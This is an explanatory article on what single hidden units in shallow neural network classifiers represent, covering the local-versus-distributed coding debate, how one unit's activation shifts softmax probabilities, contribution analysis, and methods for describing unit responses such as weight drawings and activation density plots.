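# What individual hidden units represent in shallow neural network classifiers, and how they affect the output

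## What is a hidden unit, and what would it mean for one to represent something?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated weighted addition, with weights that come from examples and not from a programmer. A classifier is a network whose output is a choice among classes: given the brightness of every pixel in a scanned handwritten digit, for instance, it produces a score for each of the digits 0 to 9. Between the input numbers and the class scores lie the hidden units. They are "hidden" because they are neither input nor output, and the training examples contain no target values for them. A shallow network has exactly one layer of hidden units. (Some papers call this a two-layer network and others a three-layer one, depending on whether they count the input.)

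Since the 1980s, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have disagreed about what a single unit in such a network represents. One view is that training produces units with their own meanings, such as a unit for "7" that is active for sevens and nothing else. Another is that only the joint pattern over many units has meaning, and a single unit means no more than a single letter does in a word. Shallow networks are well suited to studying this question because researchers can read every weight and activation exactly.

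### The equations

Let the input be a list of numbers x = (x_1, …, x_n). Hidden unit j has one incoming weight for each input number, which together form the list w_j, and one extra number b_j, its bias. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function s:

h_j = s(w_j·x + b_j)

The result, h_j, is the unit's activation. Each class k then receives a score, its logit:

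z_k = Σ_j v_kj h_j + c_k

Here v_kj is the outgoing weight from unit j to class k, and c_k is the bias for class k. The product v_kj h_j is unit j's contribution to the logit for class k. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Two common choices of s are the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sigmoid, s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The ReLU, s(a) = max(0, a), leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, bias 0.5 and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.87, which the sigmoid turns into an activation of 0.70; a ReLU would leave it at 0.87. Without a nonlinear s, the hidden layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

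The network starts with small random weights. Training runs labelled examples through it, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. These steps repeat until the error is small.

That procedure doesn't specify what any hidden unit should respond to. Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as ordinary logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier that adds up weighted features) applied to features that the network has learned.

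### Exclusive-or, with two hidden units

Exclusive-or is the smallest standard problem that needs hidden units. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that no single unit can compute it from the raw inputs. To see why, suppose the score w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b is positive for (0,1) and (1,0) and not positive for the other two inputs. Then w_1 + b and w_2 + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w_1 + w_2 + 2b. But (0,0) requires b ≤ 0 and (1,1) requires w_1 + w_2 + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives w_1 + w_2 + 2b ≤ 0, so no values of w_1, w_2 and b can satisfy all four conditions.

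Two ReLU hidden units are enough to compute XOR. In the solution that Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, the units are h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is h1 − 2h2.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The activation of h1 is the number of ones in the input, and h2 is active only when both inputs are 1, so it detects "and". The output needs both units to classify every input correctly. If h2 is active, the answer must be 0, but if h2 is inactive, the answer could be 0 or 1. The value of h1 does determine the answer, which is 1 when h1 is 1 and 0 when h1 is 0 or 2. But the output has only one weight for h1, so the effect of h1 on the score is proportional to its activation, and no single cut-off on h1 separates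 (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1).

A network can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, with a single hidden unit if the inputs also connect directly to the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) drew such a network in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, using units that are either on or off. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its outgoing weight of −2 then cancels the inputs' direct contributions to the output. They remarked that the hidden unit acts as just a third input to the output unit.

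They also trained a network of this shape with graded units, and after 558 passes through the four patterns it had reached a different solution, in which the hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on. So even a task this small does not determine what a hidden unit will represent, because detecting "both" and detecting "neither" work equally well. Rumelhart and colleagues also pointed out that units in a larger layer would stay identical if they started with equal weights, because they would receive identical corrections. Training therefore starts from random weights.

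### Local codes and distributed representations

A unit is a local code for a class if a single cut-off on its activation separates all tested members of the class from all other tested inputs. By this standard, the exclusive-or network contains no local code for its class.

The opposite notion comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit helps represent many items. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2009) compared this to a football crowd that makes huge pictures by holding up coloured squares, where one person may hold up the same colour for several pictures.

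Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network that illustrates the idea, with eight input patterns, eight matching outputs and only three hidden units, too few for each pattern to have its own. Training produced something close to a binary code. The second pattern gave activations of 0, 1, 0, the third gave 1, 1, 0 and the fourth gave 1, 1, 1, while some of the others included values of one half. The middle unit was on for four of the eight patterns, so its state narrows the input only to four possibilities.

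Such a code can also arise without a shortage of units. The same group trained a network to classify strings of six bits as symmetric or not, and two hidden units were enough. Both stayed off for a symmetric string, and at least one came on for any other. One unit being off therefore does not show that a string is symmetric, because the class "symmetric" corresponds to both being off at once.

### Two meanings of "localised"

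A unit's receptive field is the part or pattern of the input that its incoming weights make it respond to. When that part is a small region, such as one corner of an image, the unit has a localised receptive field. Localised receptive fields are largely unrelated to local codes, though the two are easily confused.

There are sixteen possible images of four pixels in a row, where each pixel is dark (0) or bright (1). Suppose the class of interest is "the whole row is bright". The unit p = relu(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3) is active only for the all-bright image, so it is a perfect local code for the class, even though it has weights on all four pixels. The unit q = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) has a localised receptive field, since it has weights only on the two left-hand pixels. But it is not a local code for the class, because it is equally active for four images, only one of which is all bright.

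If we change the class to "the left half is bright" and leave q as it was, q becomes a local code. Whether a unit's receptive field is localised depends only on its weights, but whether the unit is a local code also depends on which classes somebody has chosen.

Some of the argument about brains depends on this. Roy (2012) argues in *A theory of the brain* that localist representation is widespread in the brain from the earliest stages of sensory processing, partly on the evidence that cells in the visual cortex have receptive fields tuned to edges at particular angles. One can interpret such a cell by itself, but an edge at a given angle occurs in pictures of almost everything, so the cell is local for edges and not for objects. Roy accepts this, and holds that a unit can respond to many higher-level things and still be localist. By that definition, h2 in the exclusive-or network is also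 localist, since "both inputs are on" counts as a meaning. Saying that a network has localist units is then a much weaker claim than saying that it has a unit for each class.

### The dispute

Both 1986 chapters appeared in the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), which gave its name to a school of psychology. Hinton and colleagues granted that giving each entity its own unit is the simplest scheme and the easiest to understand. They argued for distributed schemes, which represent each entity as a pattern over many units, mainly because they generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, the weight changes also make the network more likely to output that gorillas like onions. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla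 unit, so the modeller has to add a mechanism to extend the fact to gorillas. Hinton and colleagues conceded that a local scheme with such a mechanism is hard to tell apart from a distributed one, because many units end up active in both.

Others in the school drew a stronger conclusion about single units. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that the concepts people have words for correspond to patterns over many units, and that a single unit stands for something finer that need not have a name. Jeffrey Elman wrote in 1995, in a passage Roy quotes, that distributed codes typically make it impossible to get interpretable information from the activity of single hidden units. Jeffrey Bowers, a critic of the school, attributes to it the claim that *all* knowledge takes a distributed form (*Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*).

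On the localist side, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe calls a code local if one can interpret a unit's activity directly, and distributed if one must first know the activity of the other units. The psychologist Mike Page uses a different criterion. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, maintained that a model is localist if it has local units, even if it also has distributed ones. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, restated the requirement that at least one unit respond maximally to each familiar item of the kind in question, such as each known word. Such a unit may respond more weakly to similar items, and several units may share one item. The exclusive-or network does not meet this requirement for its four input patterns, because h1 and h2 both peak at (1,1) and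 no unit peaks at any of the other three.

Bowers extended the argument to the brain in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), which argues that grandmother cells are biologically credible. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that codes for one familiar person or thing. Critics usually object that there cannot be a neuron for everything one might ever see. Bowers replies in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that nobody proposed this, since the theory covers only familiar items.

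Plaut and McClelland (2000) replied to Page from the PDP side in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, and their reply bears most directly on trained classifiers. They objected to modellers deciding in advance that units stand for meaningful things, and proposed letting the network learn the task and then examining the representations it develops. They expected these to depend on the task. Training should produce dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs call for similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud, and sparse patterns that come close to one unit per item when similar inputs call for unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces. They admitted that this tendency was not well documented, but the prediction can be tested, and it makes the difference between the two kinds of representation a matter of degree.

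Part of the disagreement is about the word "distributed", which the philosopher Tim van Gelder showed in 1991 to have several meanings. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* sets them out. A representation may be *extended*, meaning that it uses many units for each item. It may be a *coarse code*, in which each unit responds to a broad range of inputs and the overlap among units identifies the exact one. Or it may involve *superposition*, in which the same units represent different items, and van Gelder thought this was the sense that mattered. A representation can be distributed in one sense but not in another. For example, ten identical units that respond only to sevens form an extended representation of "7", although each unit is a local code.

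Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes a further distinction using Thorpe's examples of coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen combinations. A local code for them needs sixteen units, a code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs eight, and a binary code needs four. Both smaller codes represent the combinations in a distributed way, but every unit in the eight-unit code has a clear meaning ("red", "square"), while no unit in the four-unit code does. Elman's inference that distributed codes are uninterpretable therefore holds for only some of them.

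Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, object to any definition of a local unit that rests on meaning. If a unit counts as local once it has a clear label, then anyone can make it local by inventing a word for whatever it responds to. This is a fair complaint against Thorpe and Roy, but it is much weaker for a classifier, because the list of classes exists before anyone looks at the units.

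### What evidence would count

The best evidence for the localist view would be a unit that separates one class from all others by a cut-off, in a network that wasn't designed to contain one. Page's definition requires such units for every class, so one or two would not satisfy it. The evidence would favor the PDP view if the class were easy to read from the whole layer but impossible to read from any single unit, and if each unit affected many classes. Another test is to remove units. LibreTexts reports that Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) did this in a network with 16 hidden units that had learned a logic problem, and found that the more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it. Removing a unit without causing damage is weaker evidence, because Page allows several units to represent the same thing.

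A very selective unit is not decisive evidence that a network uses a local code. *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, a reply to Bowers from the PDP side, argues that he took too narrow a view of distributed codes, some of which contain highly selective units.

Page argued that his opponents had made a similar mistake. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analyzed recordings from 14 face-responsive neurons in macaque monkeys and found that the number of faces they could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used. They took this as proof of a distributed code. Page replied that a cell representing his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a picture of a giant wrestler. The cell would therefore help distinguish his grandmother from the wrestler even though it represents neither, and more such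 cells would help more. He then built a network that was localist by design, fed it data from 110 photographs of faces, and reproduced the pattern found in the monkey recordings.

His argument shows that the evidence doesn't establish a distributed code, but it doesn't show that the monkeys had a local one. With data from only 14 cells in a whole region of cortex, nobody could check whether each face had some other cell that responded most strongly to it. In a shallow classifier, one can run every test input through the network and inspect every unit.

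## How does one unit's activation change the class probabilities?

Only simple arithmetic follows the hidden layer of a shallow classifier, so a single unit's effect on the output has an exact formula. Some of the results are ones you would not expect from the signs of the weights alone.

### Odds between two classes

The softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_l exp(z_l)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Every class has the same denominator, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. Taking the logarithm of the ratio then gives

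ln(p_k / p_l) = z_k − z_l = (c_k − c_l) + Σ_j (v_kj − v_lj) h_j

The left-hand side is the log-odds of class k against class l. It is zero when the two classes are equally likely, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the odds in favour of k. Each hidden unit adds one term to the right-hand side, and the size of that term does not depend on the other units.

A unit's effect on the class probabilities is more complicated. Suppose a classifier has two hidden units, three classes and no biases, and some input produces activations of 2 and 1.

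| Class | Weight from unit 1 | Weight from unit 2 | Contribution of unit 1 | Contribution of unit 2 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.03 |

The exponentials of the three logits are 9.03, 4.48 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 13.87, gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. Setting unit 1 to zero changes the logits to 0.2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities to 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26.

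Unit 1 adds 1.0 to B's logit through a positive weight, yet B is less likely when the unit is active (0.32) than when it is silent (0.43), because the unit adds twice as much to A's logit. Activating the unit raises B's log-odds against C by 2.0 and lowers its log-odds against A by 1.0, and B loses more probability to A than it gains from C.

The effect on B isn't even always in the same direction. Here are the probabilities for several activations of unit 1, with unit 2 held at 1:

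| Activation of unit 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.426 | 0.258 |
| 0.33 | 0.378 | 0.433 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.409 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.323 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.154 | 0.002 |

B's probability rises slightly at first, while C still has a good deal of probability to lose, and then falls as A's probability comes to account for most of the total.

### The derivative

The derivative of the probability with respect to the activation explains this pattern. The logarithm of p_k is z_k − ln Σ_l exp(z_l). When h_j increases, the first part changes at the rate v_kj and the second at the rate Σ_l p_l v_lj. Multiplying the difference by p_k gives

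dp_k/dh_j = p_k (v_kj − Σ_l p_l v_lj)

The sum in the brackets is the average of the unit's outgoing weights, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. A small increase in the activation raises a class's probability only if the weight to that class is above this average. When unit 1 is at zero, the average is 0.40, so B's weight of 0.5 is above it and the slope for B is +0.04. When unit 1 is at 2, A is much more likely and the average rises to 0.80. The slopes are then +0.13 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.03 for C, which add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

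So only the differences between a unit's outgoing weights affect the probabilities. Subtracting 1 from all three of unit 1's weights gives 0, −0.5 and −1.5, and the network still produces exactly the same probabilities for every input, although none of these weights is positive. Training by plain gradient descent on the usual error measure leaves the sum of a unit's outgoing weights at its random initial value, because the corrections to those weights always add up to zero across the classes.

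In *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Denœux (2018) removes the arbitrary part of each unit's weights by subtracting their plain average. For unit 1 this gives 0.67, 0.17 and −0.83. B's weight is still positive because the plain average counts all classes equally, while the average in the derivative counts each class in proportion to its probability. No fixed adjustment to the weights can make their signs match the direction in which the probabilities change for every input.

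In the dispute over local and distributed codes, it matters that a unit can change the probabilities of many classes without being part of a distributed code. A unit with a weight of 1 to class A and 0 to every other class changes all the probabilities, because they must sum to 1, but it doesn't change the odds among the other classes. The odds, and therefore the differences between weights, show whether a unit affects only one class.

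A unit's contribution has little effect on a prediction that is already nearly certain, because the derivative is then small. With two classes, the derivative is p(1 − p) times the difference between the weights, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A unit that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996. Removing a unit may therefore barely change the probability even if its contribution to the log-odds is large.

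### Contribution analysis

The practice of measuring a unit's effect by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weight goes back to contribution analysis, which Sanger published in 1989. Researchers at the time usually looked at either the weights or the activations. Sanger argued that neither is enough, because a unit has little effect on the output if either one is small. He also multiplied the product by the sign of the correct answer, so that a positive contribution always moved the output toward the correct answer. He tried the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English.

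In 1993 Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* applied contribution analysis to networks that add hidden units one at a time during training and also connect the inputs directly to the outputs. Hidden unit activations give an incomplete picture of such a network, because much of the computation goes through the direct connections. Contributions can be computed for both inputs and hidden units. The paper then analyzed the contributions with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns of variation in a large table.

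One task was to determine whether the sum of two numbers was greater than, less than or equal to a third. The hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". It did not need to add the numbers, because the network's weighted sums already did that. Contribution analysis identified the role of a single unit in this task, but not in a graded version of exclusive-or, where the hidden units jointly separated the four quadrants of the input.

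In a harder task, the network had to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point lay on. Multiplying by the sign of the correct answer made points opposite each other on the two spirals look alike, because it removed the difference in sign between them. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane dropped the sign, arguing that a network has no access to the correct answer while it computes its output. This left only the product of weight and activation.

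They also stopped rescaling the contributions to a common spread before the analysis. A unit's contribution to one output is its activation times a fixed weight, so dividing by the spread cancels the size of that weight. With both changes, two components together separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral, where the earlier versions had shown no separation. On graded exclusive-or, the largest component now distinguished the two answers, and three of the hidden units in the network they examined contributed heavily to that component.

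Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* also compares each contribution with the total of all contributions to the same output, including the threshold. If the ratio is above 1, removing that contribution alone would reverse the sign of the total and so change the output's decision. In one simple model, every input depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, but no input did when the network had more than about 150 hidden units.

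All these networks had a separate sigmoid for each output, so the sign of a unit's contribution to an output shows whether it raises or lowers that output. With a softmax, the direction depends on how the unit's contributions to the different classes compare, not just on their signs, as class B in the example shows.

### When a unit's activation predicts a class but lowers its probability

Another way to relate a unit to a class is to group the test inputs by the unit's activation and compute the fraction of each group that belongs to the class. This estimates P(class given activation). The resulting curve can rise even when increasing the unit's activation lowers the network's probability for the class, and vice versa, so it doesn't measure the unit's effect.

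In a hypothetical set of 100 handwritten characters, 50 are As and 50 are Bs. An A contains slightly more ink than a B, and a thick pen adds more ink to either. Unit 1 responds to the total amount of ink and unit 2 only to the thickness of the pen. The writers with thick pens happened to write more As.

| Kind of image | Number | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, thin pen | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A, thin pen | 20 | 1 | 0 |
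| B, thick pen | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| A, thick pen | 30 | 3 | 2 |

No cut-off on unit 1 separates the classes, but a network can separate them by correcting the amount of ink for the thickness of the pen. For example, it can set the log-odds of A against B to 4h_1 − 4h_2 − 2. The log-odds are then +2 for every A and −2 for every B, so the network gives class A a probability of 0.88 when the input is an A and 0.12 when it is a B.

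Unit 2 lowers the log-odds of A by 8 on a thick-pen image, even though the curve shows that As are more common when the unit is active (60% of images) than when it is silent (40%). Setting the unit to zero for a thick B raises the log-odds from −2 to +6, so the network wrongly classifies the image as an A. Any weights that classify all four kinds of image correctly must give unit 2 a lower weight for A than for B.

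The disagreement arises because the two units are correlated. Unit 2 is useful mainly because it indicates how much of unit 1's activation to discount.

Researchers who decode brain recordings have the same problem. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* notes that an electrode's weight may reflect both its relevance to the task and noise that the filter has to remove. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* used magnetic recordings to tell whether people were hearing "ba" or "da", and applied a standard remedy from Haufe and colleagues. The main step is to multiply the weights by the covariances among the sensors. In the pen example, this turns the weights 4 and −4 into 1.4 and 0.4, so unit 2 now favours A, in agreement with the curve. The transformed values describe what each unit's activation indicates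 about the class, but predicting an intervention requires the original weights, which describe what the activation does to the output.

Bullinaria found a large gap of this kind in a network trained to read words aloud. It had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed. He used a standard statistical procedure to find the direction in the space of hidden activations that best separated words with a long "i", such as "pint", from words with a short one, such as "give". This direction was 113 degrees from the one defined by the network's output weights, so it pointed partly the opposite way. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angle was 24 degrees. Bullinaria attributed the larger angle to the spare units, whose noise lets the procedure separate the words in many ways that the network itself does not use.

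### Contributions as evidence

Since contributions add up, it is natural to think of them as pieces of evidence. Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, supports this reading under certain conditions. Suppose the units are conditionally independent, meaning that within each class the activation of one unit tells nothing about the activation of another. Then

ln [P(A given h) / P(B given h)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ_j ln [P(h_j given A) / P(h_j given B)]

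The first term on the right is the log-odds before seeing any activations. Each unit then adds the logarithm of how much more probable its activation is under A than under B. Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logical Activation Functions* that a layer of a neural network performs this kind of sum. For the two sums to match term by term, each logarithm must also change linearly with the activation.

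A unit that is either on or off always meets the second condition. If it is on for 80% of As and 20% of Bs, then being on adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds of A over B, and being off subtracts the same amount. A weight difference of 2.77 and a bias of −1.39 reproduce both values. If two such units are independent within each class and there are equal numbers of As and Bs, the log-odds when both units are on are 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* (McClelland, 2013) makes the general point that logistic and softmax units compute exact Bayesian probabilities when their weights and biases are the logarithms of the right probabilities.

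If the second unit is a copy of the first, it adds no information, so the correct odds when both are on are 4 to 1. A trained network can produce these odds because training adjusts all the weights together, but the two weight differences only need to sum to 2.77. They could be 1.39 each, 2.77 and 0, or 5.00 and −2.23. The network's probabilities are correct in every case, but one can infer almost nothing from either unit's contribution about how much evidence that unit provides.

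*A Bayesian Approach to Recurrence in Neural Networks* (Garner and Tong, 2019) covers the milder cases in between. If the values entering the softmax jointly follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix in every class, a softmax with the correct weights gives the exact class probabilities, even when those values are correlated. The correct weights depend on the inverse of the whole covariance matrix, so each unit's weight also depends on the units it is correlated with. The sum of the units' contributions is therefore valid evidence for a class, but one unit's contribution is not valid evidence by itself. Garner and Tong add that the outputs of sigmoid hidden units are not normally distributed, since they lie between 0 and 1. Under a distribution that suits them better, the evidence is linear in the *logarithm* of the activation.

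There is no reason to expect trained units to be conditionally independent, since they all receive the same inputs and training rewards only correct outputs. Results from Lowe and colleagues seem to be evidence that they are independent. In small networks trained to tell excerpts from Bach's chorales from corrupted versions, they found that the units' total inputs were roughly independent, except for pairs that the network combined in a single two-input function, which were anti-correlated.

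However, in a two-class task, units that are independent over all inputs tend not to be independent within each class. If two units are both more active for Bach than for corrupted Bach, that difference contributes a positive correlation over the whole set. For the overall correlation to be zero, the units must be negatively correlated within at least one class. The finding therefore counts against treating each unit's contribution as separate evidence, at least for units that distinguish the same classes.

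### Lack of evidence and conflicting evidence

A softmax probability of 0.5 can mean that no unit provides any evidence or that strong evidence for one class cancels strong evidence for the other. Denœux distinguishes these cases with the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which can assign belief to a set of classes as well as to a single class. Assigning all belief to the set of all classes represents complete ignorance.

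With two classes, he reads each unit's term in the log-odds, together with a share of the bias, as a weight of evidence. A positive term is evidence for class 1 and a negative term is evidence for class 2. Let w⁺ be the total of the positive terms and w⁻ the total size of the negative ones. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the theory's rule for combining them leads to

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(w⁻ − w⁺))

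which is the ordinary output of the network. It depends only on the difference between w⁺ and w⁻, but the belief assignment behind it depends on both. If both are zero, all the belief goes to "class 1 or class 2". If both are 3, about 0.49 goes to each class and only 0.03 to the undecided set. The probability is 0.5 either way.

Denœux demonstrated this on data about heart attacks among South African men, using age and LDL cholesterol as the two features. In his model, an age above about 50 and a cholesterol level above about 6.87 were each evidence for a heart attack. The two features provided hardly any evidence for a man near both cut-offs, and conflicting evidence for a young man with very high cholesterol.

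He also applied the method to hidden units in a network with two hidden layers that sorted artificial data into three classes. One of the ten units in the last hidden layer supported class 1 when its activation was low, and class 2, class 3 and the pair "2 or 3" when its activation was high. The best short description of this unit is "not class 1", which someone looking only for the class that most excites the unit would miss.

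The method assumes that the units provide independent evidence, which trained units may not do. The division into evidence for and against also depends on how the bias is shared among the units, which the training data do not determine. For example, if a unit's term is +1 and 2 of the bias moves from it to another unit, the term becomes −1 while every output stays the same. Denœux chooses the division that minimizes the squared weights of evidence on the training data. This convention is reasonable, but the calculated amount of conflict depends partly on it.

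### Units as reasons

A more recent proposal doesn't use the outgoing weights at all. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, start from a philosophical theory of reasons for belief. They take a sample of labelled inputs and list a unit's activation on each, which they call the unit's reasons vector. Each input starts with some probability, usually the same for all. They multiply it by the exponential of the unit's activation on that input and rescale the results to add up to 1. Inputs that activate the unit strongly thereby gain probability at the expense of the rest. The strength with which the unit "speaks for" a class is

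½ ln (odds of the class afterwards / odds of the class before)

Each unit has a positive or negative strength for every class, so the method can describe a unit that is involved in several classes at once. For a group of units, Hornischer and Leitgeb add the units' reasons vectors.

In the pen example, unit 2 has an activation of 2 on 30 As and 20 Bs, and 0 on the rest. The odds of A go from 1 to (30e² + 20)/(20e² + 30) = 1.36, which gives a strength of 0.15 in favour of A. So unit 2 counts as a reason for A, although it makes A less likely in the network. The strength summarises what the activation indicates, like the curve of P(class given activation).

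The strength also depends on the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. The unit's contributions also stay the same, but in this example the strength would rise from 0.15 to 0.20. Comparing strengths between units is therefore risky.

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the strengths are related to a unit's effect. Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on LeNet, an older network with several layers that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, they took the 20 units in a late hidden layer with the greatest strength against it, and replaced each unit's activation with its average activation minus three times its current one. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. Making the network answer with a *particular* digit was harder.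 They changed the 20 units with the greatest strength for that digit, subtracting five times the current activation instead of three, and succeeded in about 60% of cases for seven of the ten digits.

These results show that the strengths identify groups of units that matter to the output. They are weaker evidence about single units, because each test changed 20 units at once and by large amounts. In a network with one hidden layer, the weights already give the exact effect of each unit.

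## How can one find out what a unit responds to, and what can mislead?

The weights of a shallow classifier give a unit's exact effect on every logit, but not a verbal description of what the unit responds to, such as "a horizontal stroke near the top". To find one, researchers draw the unit's incoming weights, plot its activations, average the inputs that activate it, or look for the input that activates it most. These methods can lead to different descriptions of the same unit.

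### Drawing the incoming weights

If the input is an image, a hidden unit has one weight for each pixel, so one can draw its weights w as an image of the same size, with positive weights in white and negative ones in black. Among inputs x of the same length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), the weighted sum w·x is greatest when x is proportional to w, so the drawing also shows the pattern that the unit responds to most. Engineers call such a pattern a filter. Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, trained a network whose units became filters for telling apart noisy patterns that resembled formants, the bands of strong frequencies in speech.

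The drawing omits the bias, which can completely change the description of the unit. In the four-pixel example, relu(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3) is active only when the whole row is bright. With a bias of zero instead of −3, the unit has the same drawing but counts bright pixels.

Some weights may also be meaningless. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so if a pixel is blank in every training image, its weight stays at its random starting value, unless the training method also shrinks all weights. In drawings of units trained on handwritten digits, the specks near the edges are often these random starting values.

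Gorman and Sejnowski's *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988) was an early attempt to interpret the hidden units of a working classifier. The network classified sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a roughly cylindrical rock. According to *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description that accompanies the public data, the dataset contained 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from rock, recorded at many angles. Each echo was represented by 60 numbers between 0 and 1, which gave the energy in successive frequency bands. The network had 60 inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs, and was trained for 300 passes through the examples.

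In the main experiment, Gorman and Sejnowski grouped similar echoes and divided each group between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each. Without hidden units, the network classified 73.1% of the test echoes correctly. Two hidden units raised this to 85.7%, three to 87.6% and twelve to 90.4%. With 24, accuracy was 89.2%, but the difference between 12 and 24 units was well within the variation between runs. Three trained human listeners scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have used information in the raw sound that is missing from the 60 numbers.

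To interpret the hidden units, Gorman and Sejnowski multiplied each input by its weight to a given unit and grouped echoes with similar products. This resembles contribution analysis applied one layer earlier. They concluded that the units encoded the echo's bandwidth, onset and decay.

These descriptions are plausible, but they overlap. The sonar pulse rose in frequency and the higher bands were measured later, so the 60 inputs are ordered by both frequency and time. A unit with large weights on the last few inputs could be responding to high frequencies or to the late part of the echo. An echo that starts early and fades late on this scale also has a wide bandwidth. We can't tell from the weights which description is right, because frequency and time always vary together in the data.

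The descriptions also apply to these two kinds of target seen from familiar angles. When the echoes were divided randomly into training and test sets, without regard to angle, the best result was only 84.7%.

### Plotting every activation

A more direct method is to run every input through the network and plot each one as a dot whose horizontal position is the unit's activation. Giving each class its own row makes it easy to see whether the unit is a local code for a particular class.

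Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues used such plots in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995). They trained a network to identify the type of a logical argument and whether it was valid. Its hidden units were "value units", which have a bell-shaped activation function in place of the sigmoid:

h = exp(−π(a − μ)²)

Here a is the weighted sum of the inputs. The activation peaks at 1 when a equals μ and falls towards zero on both sides. Berkeley and colleagues also moved each dot up or down by a random amount, so that dots with the same activation would not hide each other.

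The dots fell into narrow vertical bands with gaps between them. The researchers then looked for properties shared by all the input patterns in a band, such as a single input unit that was always on or always off, or a pair of input units that always agreed or always differed. Almost every band could be interpreted this way, and the bands helped to explain how the network reached its answers.

Suppose, for example, that a value unit has weights of 1 and −1 from two on-or-off inputs, and μ = 0. If the inputs agree, a is 0 and the activation is 1. If they differ, a is 1 or −1, and the activation is 0.04 either way. The plot of the unit's activations therefore has two bands, one meaning "same" and the other "different". A single sigmoid or ReLU unit can't separate these cases, because that would require it to compute exclusive-or.

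A unit with four bands may give different information in each, which weakens the assumption that a unit has only one meaning. None of the bands needs to match a class, and averaging across them would hide their differences.

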